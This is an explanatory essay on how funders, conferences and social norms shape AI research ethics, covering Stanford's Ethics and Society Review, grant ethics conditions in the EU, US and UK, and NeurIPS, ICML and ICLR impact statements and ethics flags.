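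The limit has a sensible purpose. Almost any research could eventually harm somebody, so a board with authority over every consequence could delay whatever it disliked. But some specialists now doubt that the limit suits AI. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a post on the blog of PRIM&R, an American association for research ethics, suggests that it may be time to revisit the limit. Microsoft Research has run a review programme since 2013 that also considers risks to communities and societies.

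*Pushing the Limits* (2026) proposes that university ethics committees should also review computing research for its environmental impact. It warns that researchers who think the criteria are unrealistic may not submit their projects, a concern that fits Baum's view of rules.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Reviewers who want to consider a technology's effects on society have to decide when to do it. David Collingridge described why the timing is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, other people have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

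Some invented figures show what is at stake. Before training begins, the screening group can switch from version A to version B for €5,000. Reviewers think there is a 20% chance that version A will do €100,000 of harm, so the switch is worth making:

0.2 × €100,000 = €20,000.

Two years later everybody knows that version A does the harm. By then employers have arranged their hiring around it, and replacing it would cost €150,000, so it stays. An early review can therefore pay off even if the reviewers are usually wrong and the group spends its €5,000 for nothing in four out of five such cases. But the reviewers need some foresight. If they had put the chance of harm at 2%, they would have calculated an expected harm of only €2,000 and let version A through.

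Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake, as he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The screening group could follow this advice by keeping the data needed to retrain the model and licensing the model on terms that let the group withdraw a faulty version.

### From the statement to the money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) intervenes while projects are still easy to change. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein, the political scientist Margaret Levi, the bioethicist David Magnus and the philosopher Debra Satz set it up in 2020 with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research. Bernstein and his colleagues saw that AI researchers could avoid review by an institutional review board (IRB) but still needed funding.

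Applicants for an HAI grant add a statement, usually about a page long, to their proposal. They first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to people in other parts of the world. They then name principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain which design decisions put the principles into practice. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

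HAI next judges the proposals on their merits, as it would without the ESR, and sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective, such as history or sociology. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel uses the ratings, which applicants don't see, to pick the hardest cases to discuss together.

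All applicants receive the comments. The panel clears some projects at once and asks the other teams to reply, and some may have to do so more than once. A panel chair handles these exchanges, partly to avoid conflict between the anonymous reviewers and their colleagues. Stanford University allows one to two weeks for this stage. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. HAI has kept the final decision, so it could fund a project against the panel's advice.

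### What happened to particular proposals

Stanford HAI (2024) describes a proposal for an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The tool could help chemists avoid making dangerous substances by accident, but someone looking for a poison could use the same predictions. The researchers noticed this risk themselves while working through the examples in the ESR's template. They promised to publicise the intended uses and to monitor how people used the tool.

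The panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users and encouraged stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more advice, which led the ESR to start work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

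The review made these researchers work harder on the problem. Monitoring would also count as a research change, since it affects how the team releases the tool. But Stanford HAI does not report whether the team built the tool differently or whether the monitoring ever caught anyone. The panel could recognise the danger but had no ready method for dealing with it.

Other teams' promises varied widely in strength. A group that wanted to build AI tutors agreed to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on diverse groups of pupils. A group working on sensors that detect stress at work first promised only to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and a further exchange, it agreed to explain the privacy protections in all its papers. That might influence other researchers, but it would not change the sensor available to an employer who wanted to watch his staff.

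Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) reports a larger effect on a project about buildings that sense how their occupants feel. The panel worried that employers could use such buildings to monitor staff. Sarah Billington, the civil engineer in charge, said her team was already discussing privacy but had not thought through misuse by future employers. The team began looking for new ways to anonymise the data and widened its research to ask which uses of their data people would accept.

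### The first year in numbers

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. All six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) went through at least one round of feedback. The panel supported every project in the end.

In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This is fairly good evidence that outsiders add something, because Bernstein and colleagues took the figure from the written comments rather than from anyone's memory. Panel members suggested ways to reduce a risk only six times. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was deciding how important a concern was.

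Bernstein, Levi and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants (*Ethics and Society Review*, 2021). Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects replied, and the published percentages are consistent with 26 individual answers. Of these respondents, 15 (58%) felt that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Because so few people answered, the 95% confidence interval is wide (37–77%) and includes shares below half.

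All the respondents would submit to the ESR again, though 37% of those the panel had cleared at once would do so only if they had to. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and told Stanford University's *Q&A* that he was surprised by how few he heard.

The interviews give a more modest picture than the survey. Outside researchers spoke to 16 grant holders from 15 projects, with these results:

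| Effect on the project's design | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Named a concrete change | 4 |
| Too early to name one, but expected an influence | 6 |
| Saw no change | 5 |
| Might have changed something, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four described significant changes, and one of those had altered the project's main research question. If nobody outside the interviews changed anything, the ESR produced concrete changes in at most four of the 35 seed projects, or about 11%. If every expected influence happened and the people who weren't interviewed were like those who were, the share would be ten in 16, or 63%. The true share is probably well inside that range. Even 11% would be respectable for a page of writing and a couple of weeks' delay. The last interviewee in the table also shows that a review before funding can still come too late.

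The evaluation had no control group, so it could not show what these researchers would have done without the ESR. Some had chosen to apply partly because of the review, so they may have been more willing than most to change their plans. Respondents might also have wanted to please a funder they hoped to approach again. The survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had intervened most often.

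HAI could easily set up a better test by choosing half of its selected proposals at random for review and funding the others immediately. A year later, assessors who didn't know which projects had been reviewed could compare each proposal with the data, code and models it produced. *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers*, from Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, reports that participants in a workshop the center organised, several of them from the ESR itself, asked for trials of this general kind in many institutions.

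It is also unclear how the panel would treat a project it could not improve. A record without rejections may mean that researchers and reviewers cooperated well, or that the reviewers settled for too little. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects. A team that objected to the panel's demands could also take its proposal to another funder, as long as few funders ask for such a review.

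### Growth since the first year

By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI. Bias was the most common risk in HAI's projects (80%), followed by deliberate misuse (61%), worsening inequality (60%), loss of privacy (45%) and harm from errors in the tool (34%).

These figures record what researchers and panel members noticed, which may differ from the harm the projects go on to do. A panel with other members might notice other things. For instance, the seven risks on the published list don't include people losing control of a system, a possibility that many of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey took seriously. HAI's grants may include few projects where that risk arises. The 2024 figures also don't measure how many designs changed, and no later evaluation of the ESR seems to have repeated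 the survey of 2020–21.

Stanford University (2023) claimed that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model, and The Stanford Daily reported that researchers outside HAI's programme had voluntarily asked for reviews. But no one appears to have published an evaluation of a similar process elsewhere, so the evidence still comes from one rich university where ethicists and social scientists are readily available.

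The review is also hard to scale. Fifteen panel members shared the first 41 proposals, with two readers for each, so members read between five and six on average. With 400 proposals, the same panel would have to read about 53 each. Bernstein and his colleagues estimate that a first check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number that reaches the faculty, which would still leave each member with about 27.

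Some critics doubt that such reviews can work even with enough readers. Computing researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argue that ethics statements and reviews like Stanford's raise awareness but have made little progress, because researchers rarely look for undesirable consequences systematically. Several of Stanford's applicants asked for training, worked examples and more specific questions. The newer template partly meets this request by listing common concerns.

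### Conditions in European, American and British grants

Larger public funders also ask about ethics, but their questions and the consequences for the money differ.

| Scheme | Main question | Effect on the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | How could the results harm society, and what will the team do about it? | HAI waits for the panel's advice, then decides |
| EU ethics appraisal | Does the project meet standards on matters such as participants, data, animals and misuse? | Often adds conditions, very rarely leads to rejection |
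| US National Science Foundation, broader impacts | How could the project benefit society? | Counts towards the decision to fund |
| UK responsible innovation | Does the team think ahead, question its aims, involve others and adjust? | Usually no fixed effect |

The EU has the most experience with ethics review of large numbers of proposals. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014–2020, applicants completed a checklist of ethics issues. Once a proposal was in line for funding, at least two outside experts usually screened it, and serious cases went on to a fuller assessment. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined 8,482 proposals from three competitive grant schemes. The experts who reviewed the proposals had attached conditions to 58% of them.

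In those proposals, applicants declared about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts found about 18,300. The ratio was highest in the physical sciences and engineering, where experts found more than three issues for every one declared. These figures overstate how much the average applicant missed, because Buljan and colleagues left out the 42% of proposals that needed no conditions. They are still consistent with Stanford's experience that researchers overlook risks that an outsider can see.

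Most of the issues concerned the conduct of the research, such as consent, personal data or work in non-EU countries. The checklist also included misuse and military applications, and Horizon Europe, the next programme, added AI as a separate category. The timing was weaker than Stanford's, because more than 99% of the conditions in the two training schemes fell due after the grant agreement, when the funder had already committed itself. For grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, the share was 26%. Later conditions have an advantage under Collingridge's dilemma, though, because researchers by then know more about what they are building.

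The National Science Foundation defines its broader impacts criterion as the potential to benefit society. The screening group could meet it by promising to speed up hiring and train students, without mentioning version A's gap between men and women. In 2024 the ESR's organisers urged the foundation to also ask about harm, and to have reviewers judge whether a team could assess and reduce it.

That would close an obvious gap, but it could also discourage applicants from being candid. They compete for a score, so someone who admits a serious risk may lose to a rival who doesn't mention the same one. The ESR avoids much of this problem because its panel sees only projects that HAI already wants to fund, and does not rank them against each other. The foundation would do better to select projects first and then review their ethics, as HAI does, than to add harm to the existing score.

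The British approach is broader and less formal. In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten asked researchers and funders to anticipate possible effects, reflect on their own aims and assumptions, include the public and other outsiders, and respond by changing course. The last step comes closest to changing the research itself, since a team could hold workshops and write scenarios for years without changing course.

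Their main example was a British project on cooling the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers planned to test the equipment with a balloon, a long hose and some water. The test was nearly harmless, so it would have passed an ordinary safety check. But the funders made it conditional on a separate review, which also covered how the team would explain its purpose, consider later uses and find out what the public thought. The review panel wanted more work on these questions, and the funders postponed the flight. The project's leader cancelled the test in 2012, after a dispute over a patent application had added to doubts about how to govern the technology.

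Here a review did stop part of a project, though the patent dispute makes it hard to say how much credit the review deserves. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the funders, adopted a version of the framework in 2013. It expects the researchers it supports to innovate responsibly but leaves most of the method to them. This lets a team fit its efforts to the project and avoids the box-ticking that Stanford's applicants disliked. But it would also let the screening group hold one discussion about fairness, record it and build version A, unless its funder set a point at which the group had to show what it had changed before receiving the rest of the money.

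## Impact statements and ethics review at conferences

Researchers who never apply for grants still want to publish. In machine learning they publish mainly at conferences, and hiring committees value a paper at NeurIPS, ICML or the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) about as much as committees in other fields value an article in a leading journal. These conferences can therefore make demands on the screening group without funding it or having legal authority over it.

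### When a conference has leverage

A conference has leverage over the group from the time the group submits its paper until the decision, and much less afterward. During that period, several reviewers score the paper, the group replies, and the reviewers may change their scores. If a reviewer objects to version A's gap between men and women, the group has a strong reason to be accommodating during those few weeks.

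However, authors can do little more than promise changes when they respond to reviews, because neither NeurIPS nor ICML lets them upload a revised paper at that stage. After acceptance, ICML lets authors decide whether to make the changes that reviewers suggested, while NeurIPS (2026) expects them to update the paper.

Most of the research is over by the time a conference reviews the paper, so switching to version B would mean repeating the experiments. A conference also cannot keep version A from the public. NeurIPS considers papers that authors have already posted online, and a group whose paper fails review can leave it there.

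Conferences can enforce a clear rule strictly. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers without review, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had broken the rules on using AI language models. The organisers only had to establish what those reviewers had done. Judging a paper's effects on society is harder, because most of them haven't happened yet.

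### The requirement of 2020

Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed in 2018 that peer review should require authors to discuss both the negative and positive effects of their work. NeurIPS tried this in 2020 by requiring all authors to add a broader impact statement about the ethical aspects of their research and its possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them.

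The organisers were unclear about how a poor impact statement would affect a paper's chances. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), they promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that they might reject papers for ethical reasons.

Reviewers could also attach an ethics flag to a paper. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. They rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. Of these two conditions, only removing a dataset changes the research. The advisers also saw very few of the more than 9,000 papers submitted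 that year.

Researchers disagreed about the requirement as soon as NeurIPS announced it. Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, objected on Twitter that the social effects of AI are a difficult subject with its own specialists, and that most authors lack the expertise to say anything meaningful about them. He also asked for an example of a paper that somebody should decide not to submit because of its broader impact. Joe Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program that finds objects in images, replied that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

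Grosse and Redmon were partly talking about different things. Grosse doubted that authors could write a competent assessment, but Redmon's example suggests that a researcher can recognise an unacceptable use without one. Redmon's case was unusually easy to judge because he could see what people were doing with his software, whereas a group that has just proved a theorem has no users to observe. His decision did not end the work, since other programmers released a new version of YOLO within months.

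Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment that supports Grosse. A funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Very few mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt unequipped for the task. The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. But Prunkl and colleagues also argue that researchers are well placed to anticipate applications of their methods and identify the technical limits. Authors could sensibly supply this information, with specialists helping to judge the consequences.

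### What authors wrote

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after a year, but studies of it still give the best picture of how researchers respond when a conference asks thousands of them to write about the consequences of their work.

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The vast majority of these 37 spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed it played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another found the requirement useful because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

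Abuhamad and Rheault recruited participants through social media and research mailing lists, so researchers with strong opinions may be overrepresented. But the short times authors reported spending on their impact statements are believable, because they expected no reward for a good one. Most of those who spent less than an hour had their papers accepted anyway.

The statements fit this account. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. Authors effectively opted out in 10% of the papers, and the share was higher in theory (25%) than in applications (2%). Even the longest statement, which ran to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, described a model that OpenAI had already trained.

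Ashurst and colleagues also found more discussion of benefits than of harms. They counted synonyms of "positive", leaving out negated ones, and found an average of 4.6 per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative". Synonyms of "strength" averaged 1.3 per statement and those of "limitation" 0.6. They describe the count as a crude proxy. For example, an author who writes that a method could help doctors has named a benefit without using any of the counted words. The imbalance is moderate, since 80% of the statements contained at least one of the negative words.

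Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents by theme. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, privacy in 19% and jobs in 6%. Authors often presented a technical quality such as efficiency as a benefit without explaining who would gain from it. Some denied any harm, and others argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so made misuse no more likely. That may be true of a single paper, but many small improvements can together make misuse much easier.

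The requirement probably made authors discuss subjects they would otherwise have left out, since Birhane and her co-authors found that influential machine learning papers rarely considered harms. It is less likely to have changed the research, because Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors wrote their statements near the end of the project. NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of that year's work was well advanced, so the first year provides little evidence about whether a statement can influence a design.

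### From the statement to the checklist

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. One question was whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS (2021) let them put this discussion wherever it fitted best, but it now counted towards the page limit, so the organisers allowed extra space. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could use that space for something else, such as another experiment.

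The new guidance dealt more directly with the research itself. NeurIPS (2021) asked authors whether their data contained personal information or bias against protected groups. It told authors who identified a harm to discuss ways to reduce it, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring for misuse. The screening group could still have met these requests with version A.

The checklist is still compulsory in 2026. Under its code of ethics, the conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it asks authors to consider whether others could use their technology to discriminate. Reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee them, can flag possible violations. Ethics reviewers then comment and suggest remedies but cannot reject the paper, although the program chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare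 and says the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

ICML has kept a separate impact statement, which doesn't count toward its eight-page limit. In its 2024 and 2025 templates, ICML told authors that a standard sentence saying the work had many possible consequences, but none that needed special mention, would often be enough. Many authors therefore have no need to think about the consequences of their work. But in 2025 ICML also gave the statement a more definite purpose by telling authors whose datasets contained copyrighted material to address the issue there.

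Reviewers at ICML can also flag papers. In its 2026 guidance on flags, ICML lists systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, a use that the EU AI Act largely forbids. Suspected plagiarism and fraud go straight to the program chairs, so the ethics reviewers can deal with the research.

| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors write about harm | Answers to a compulsory checklist, with any discussion in the paper | An impact statement | An optional ethics statement |
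| Does this take space from the paper? | The discussion does | No | No |
| Can reviewers flag a paper? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are rejected papers public? | Only if the authors agree | Not by default | Yes, with their reviews |

### What changed after an ethics flag

ICLR publishes even the papers it rejects, so outsiders can check what authors did after their paper was flagged. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* to follow papers after the original reviewers no longer had influence over them.

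The researchers gathered 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before resubmitting it, so the researchers searched a public index for variants of the title, surnames and distinctive terms. The search produced 6,618 candidates. They kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

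For each pair, they located the original concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned one of five labels. They classed new wording about limitations, harms or claims as rhetorical, changes to matters such as consent, access, release or oversight as procedural, and changes to the data, models, evaluations or experimental design as changes of method. In the screening example, adding a paragraph to say that version A shortlists fewer women would be rhetorical, limiting who can download the model would be procedural, and switching to version B would be a change of method.

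| Change between the two versions | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

The research therefore changed in 76 cases, or 17%. For instance, some teams removed details that identified people, added safety tests, obtained consent or restricted access to data. In the remaining 83%, the methods and procedures that had worried the reviewer did not change. Four researchers did the coding by hand and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often two of them agreed on the same paper.

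To understand the reasons, Nishi and colleagues read the complete reviews and replies for 25 cases, chosen to cover different outcomes. The research seemed to have changed in 11 cases but not in eight, and in the other six the authors had already followed the relevant practice. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of those concessions were missing from the next version.

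In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. Researchers in this position can improve their chances next time by addressing the technical criticisms and ignoring the ethical concern.

Nishi and colleagues also asked 25 researchers for an interview, and three agreed. One described the revisions as mostly extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third accepted several of the reviewers' points and recruited 5,000 participants to relabel data, but called peer review "really about an editorial process". Three people cannot represent a whole field, but the third interview shows that authors may do a lot of new work for a resubmission,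 so reluctance to do more research doesn't fully explain the missing changes.

### How much the flags achieved

The 17% is a share of the resubmissions that the team could trace, and the true effect of flags could be higher or lower. The fate of the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers is unknown. Some authors may have dropped their projects because of the flag, much as Redmon gave up a whole field, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss these cases. If this happened to one in ten of the untraced papers, or about 141, counting them would raise the share of research changes to

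(76 + 141) / (446 + 141) = 37%.

One in ten is probably an overestimate, because researchers abandon rejected papers for many reasons. Many of the missing papers may also reappear later, since 44% of the flags date from 2026.

The lack of a comparison group could make the flags look more effective than they were, because researchers often improve a paper between submissions anyway. If 12% of similar papers without a flag also added a safety test or removed some personal data, the flags would explain only 5 of the 17 percentage points. Reviewers happen to miss some obvious privacy problems, so a follow-up study could examine later versions of those papers to see what authors do when no one has objected.

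The study also leaves out the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Conferences have more power over papers they are willing to accept, because they can make acceptance conditional on changes. NeurIPS did this with seven papers in 2020 and, as Nishi and colleagues note, with several more in 2021. Flags may well lead to more changes in these papers than in rejected ones, whose authors have no obligation to the conference.

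Some flags were presumably mistaken. Several authors replied that the reviewer had misunderstood the conventions of their field, and where this was true, they were right not to change the research. The coding does not separate these cases from those in which authors ignored a serious problem. The study is therefore good evidence that visible research changes are uncommon after a rejection, but it does not show how many of the flagged papers needed changes.

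### Proposed remedies and what they would cost

Nishi and colleagues mainly want ethics flags to carry over when a paper is submitted to another conference. Authors would disclose in confidence what kind of concern a reviewer had raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine it afresh, and the ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review.

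A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose each of four new reviewers has a 25% chance of noticing the gap in version A. The chance that all four miss it is

0.75⁴ = 0.32,

so a group that changes nothing escapes a second flag about one time in three. If each reviewer has only a 10% chance of noticing it, the group escapes about two times in three.

Disclosure would have to be compatible with anonymous review. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because they might learn who wrote it. A confidential form would avoid this problem but would rely on authors' honesty. NeurIPS and ICML normally keep rejected papers private, so another conference could not check an answer unless NeurIPS or ICML shared its files. A mistaken flag would also stay with the authors when they submitted elsewhere, and reviewers who knew this might hesitate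 to raise a doubtful case.

The extra work would be considerable. If about three quarters of the 1,100 papers ICLR flagged in 2026 were rejected or withdrawn, the same share as over the whole period, and half of those were then submitted to NeurIPS, its ethics reviewers would receive roughly 410 more papers. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to read up to five papers, so it would need more than 80 additional volunteers even if only one person read each paper.

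Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences could review the ethics of a project at an early stage and make this a condition for submitting the full paper. The screening group's project could then be reviewed before it had collected its data. But ICML received roughly 25,000 submissions, judging by the 497 papers it rejected, which were about 2% of the total. Spending only ten minutes on each would take more than 4,000 hours, not counting projects that never become papers. Researchers may not know so early where they will submit, so conferences would have to recognise one another's reviews. Groups would also have to show unpublished ideas to possible competitors. Restricting early review to projects that use personal data or involve people would save a lot of work, but it would miss many systems that become harmful only in use.

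Better-matched reviewers would address complaints from the interviews. One author said that reviewers kept repeating objections to text the team had already revised, and another thought that computer scientists had fixated on one aspect of a larger project. A comment from a specialist in employment discrimination might also persuade the screening group when a general remark about bias would not. But such specialists are scarce, and the schedule doesn't help. In 2026, the main period for NeurIPS ethics reviews lasted two weeks, and ICML took place during the first week. Matching reviewers well also does little to make authors follow the advice after a rejection.

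Prunkl and colleagues propose less demanding measures, such as clear guidance, prizes for good impact statements and encouragement to cite them. These could improve the statements, but a prize for a statement gives authors no direct reason to change the system it describes.

A conference can also publish a paper together with its own objection. In 2015, SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, received a study of internet censorship that had collected information through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the committee published it with a statement at the front about the ethical controversy. Readers learned of the problem, but the researchers still got their publication. Prunkl and colleagues conclude from this case that a committee has difficulty overseeing ethics when its field has not agreed on the norms.

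A more modest reform would make promised changes binding for accepted papers. An area chair could list the ethical changes that the authors agreed to and check that they were made before publication. This would take far less effort than a new round of reviews, and it would prevent authors from agreeing to a change and then forgetting about it. It would not affect rejected papers.

### Late review compared with review before funding

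Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place before projects receive grant funding, when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a design is still easy to change. Once the screening group is ready to submit a paper, switching to version B could also mean missing the deadline. Adding a paragraph about fairness takes almost no effort, so authors at this stage understandably prefer to change the wording rather than the design.

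Late review does have advantages. Reviewers can see the data, methods and results, whereas a funder has to rely on a plan. Funders can influence only their own applicants, but a conference reaches everyone who wants to publish there, including company researchers who never apply for grants, as long as their employers let them submit the work.

The available figures do not show which kind of review changes more research. In Stanford's first year, four of the 16 grant holders interviewed named a concrete change to their project's design, compared with 17% of the traced resubmissions at ICLR. The Stanford figure is self-reported, and some of the projects had barely begun, while the ICLR figure comes from comparing papers. The Stanford researchers had also won their grants, whereas the ICLR authors had withdrawn their papers or been rejected.

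The two reviews could support each other. A funder could record what a group promised before it started, and a conference could ask on its checklist whether the group had kept that promise. Reviewers would then check a fact about finished work, which they can do better than they can predict its effects on society. The screening group would have to state whether it had trained version B as agreed, and reviewers could compare its answer with the results in the paper.

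## Norms, teaching, persuasion and stigma

Baum used the term "dedicated intrinsic measures" for a decision maker's attempts to make the screening group want version B before any funder or conference asks for it. These measures need no legal power and little money, so a professor, a professional society or a few colleagues with a mailing list can use them. Finding out whether they work is harder, because a researcher can sincerely change her mind about AI and keep building the same model.

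### How each measure could change a researcher's mind

A social norm is a group's shared belief about what its members do or ought to do. People follow norms partly because they learn from what others do and partly because they want to belong. A doctoral student who doesn't know how many fairness tests to run will copy the groups she admires. She would also rather not present the one paper her colleagues disapprove of.

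Respected messengers persuade researchers because researchers trust them. Most researchers lack the time to check arguments outside their own speciality, so they judge those arguments partly by who makes them. A computer vision researcher may listen to a famous colleague's worries about surveillance and ignore the same worries from a campaigner.

Framing determines which of a researcher's existing values a message appeals to. "Your model is unfair" and "your model has learned the recruiters' mistakes" describe the same fault in version A, but the second presents it as a technical failure, which a proud engineer will want to fix. A message can also offer hope, since people who think they can't affect the result have little reason to try. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) urges scientists not to accept a bad outcome as inevitable and tells them they can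 push AI onto a beneficial path.

Appeals to consistency rely on a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Dickerson and colleagues (1992) used it in a water-saving study at a university swimming pool, which Baum cites. Swimmers who answered questions about their own wasteful showers and then publicly endorsed shorter ones spent less time in the shower than swimmers who did neither. A department could likewise ask a professor how many of her last three papers tested for fairness, then invite her to sign a public pledge to run such tests. She can end her discomfort by running the tests, but also by deciding that the pledge never covered this kind of project.

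Stigma works through shame and fear of exclusion. A researcher may avoid a project because good students would not join it, or because she would not want to explain it to her friends. Stigma can influence her even if she does not share their disapproval at first, though she may come to share it.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people commonly approve of. The two can conflict. A speaker who complains that hardly anybody tests for bias expresses disapproval but also tells the audience that skipping the tests is normal.

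In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) studied both kinds of norm in 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the electricity meters and left two messages on each door, a week apart. Each message gave the household's own consumption, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. A randomly chosen half of the households also received a hand-drawn face, which was happy if they had used less than the average and sad if they had used more. The average conveyed the descriptive norm, and the face conveyed the injunctive one.

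The table gives the change in daily electricity use, in kilowatt-hours, in the week after the first message.

| Households | Average only | Average and face |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average users | −1.22 | −1.72 |
| Below-average users | +0.89 | +0.24 |

Heavy users cut back. Thrifty households that saw only the average showed a boomerang effect: they used nearly 9% more than before, apparently because they had learned that they were saving more than their neighbours. Among thrifty households that also received a happy face, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero.

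The boomerang effect almost cancelled the benefit. Across all households in each group, those shown only the average saved about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per home per day, while those also shown a face saved about 0.6, or 4% of normal use.

The experiment had no control group, and households with unusually high or low use in one fortnight tend to drift back towards their normal level anyway. The best comparison is therefore between the two groups of thrifty households, which differed by 0.65 kilowatt-hours in the first week and by 0.88 over the following three. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the first difference could easily be due to chance and the second is only just statistically significant, so the boomerang effect is plausible but less certain than the paper's fame suggests.

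Larger trials support using the two norms together. In a 2018 retrospective under the same title, Schultz and colleagues describe Opower, a company that sent similar reports to millions of homes and compared many of them with randomly chosen homes that received none. Average savings ranged from 2% to 5%. In one large trial, about half the effect remained after the reports stopped. But in a reanalysis, Costa and Kahn found that some politically conservative households used more energy after a report. These were heavy users who neither gave to environmental organisations nor paid extra for renewable power, and they may have associated saving energy with people they didn't want to resemble.

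If a conference announced that the average paper reports two fairness tests, this could backfire as the first message did. Groups that run six might decide that two are enough. The organisers could avoid this by also praising the thorough groups. If hardly anyone runs such tests yet, the organisers could mention that the number of groups doing so is growing. Schultz and colleagues cite early evidence that a habit can also motivate people when it is rare but spreading quickly.

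### When researchers approve of something they don't do

AI safety researchers may not practise the independent checking that scientists generally approve of. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. One person classified all ten papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

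Navaie proposes a written code with eight principles and a scoring scheme. In a trial on eight papers, the scores were fairly consistent. The scheme needs consistent scores to be usable, but they don't show that it would change anyone's research. He also treats adoption as a coordination problem, because a group that accepts the stricter standard alone may fall behind its rivals.

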